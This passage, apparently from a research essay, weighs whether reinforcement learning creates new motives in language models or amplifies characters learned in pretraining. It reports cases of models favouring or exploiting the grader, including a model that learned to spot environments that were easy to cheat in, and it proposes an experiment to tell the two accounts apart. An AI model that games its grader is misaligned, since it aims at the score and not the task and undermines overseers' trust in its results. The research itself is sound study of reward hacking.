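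The rival claim is that reinforcement learning builds motives that no character in the text had. Its best evidence is the o3 run, where the preference for the grader kept growing while the other preferences stayed nearly flat. Some evidence also comes from inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently when they were easy to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the network's activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model was using that representation to score well.

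Neither finding shows that the motive was new. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of students who write what the examiner wants, and a good deal about how companies train language models with rewards. The model could therefore have been able to produce a character who tries to please a grader from the start, and the reward may only have made that character more common, as it did with backtracking and verification in reasoning. The selection formula predicts a steady rise in frequency for any rewarded behaviour, whatever its source.

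The character account has the opposite weakness, because it seems able to explain any result. If a model develops an odd habit, one can nearly always point to someone in the pretraining text who had a similar one. To be useful, the account has to predict how rewarding one behaviour will affect others. Inoculation prompting comes closest to such a prediction. It changes which character a rewarded action would fit, and the effect on other behaviours then changes as expected.

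Early training is important in both accounts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* argues that training can reward only the motives a model tries out, much as GRPO can reinforce only the solutions it samples. If nearly all the early successes come from reasoning about the user's needs, reward will strengthen that reasoning, even if reasoning about the grader would have scored just as well.

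An experiment like the one with the invented grammar could separate the two accounts better than further tests of finished models. Researchers would pretrain one small model on text with every mention of graders, examiners and reward removed, and another on the full text, then give both the same varied reinforcement learning. Testing the first model with documents about a grader would teach it the missing idea, but researchers could visibly change the scoring rule partway through an episode and see whether the model changed its behaviour to match. If only the model trained on the full text learned to follow the rule, reward had depended on a character already learned in pretraining. If both models learned to follow it, reward could build the tendency without such a character.
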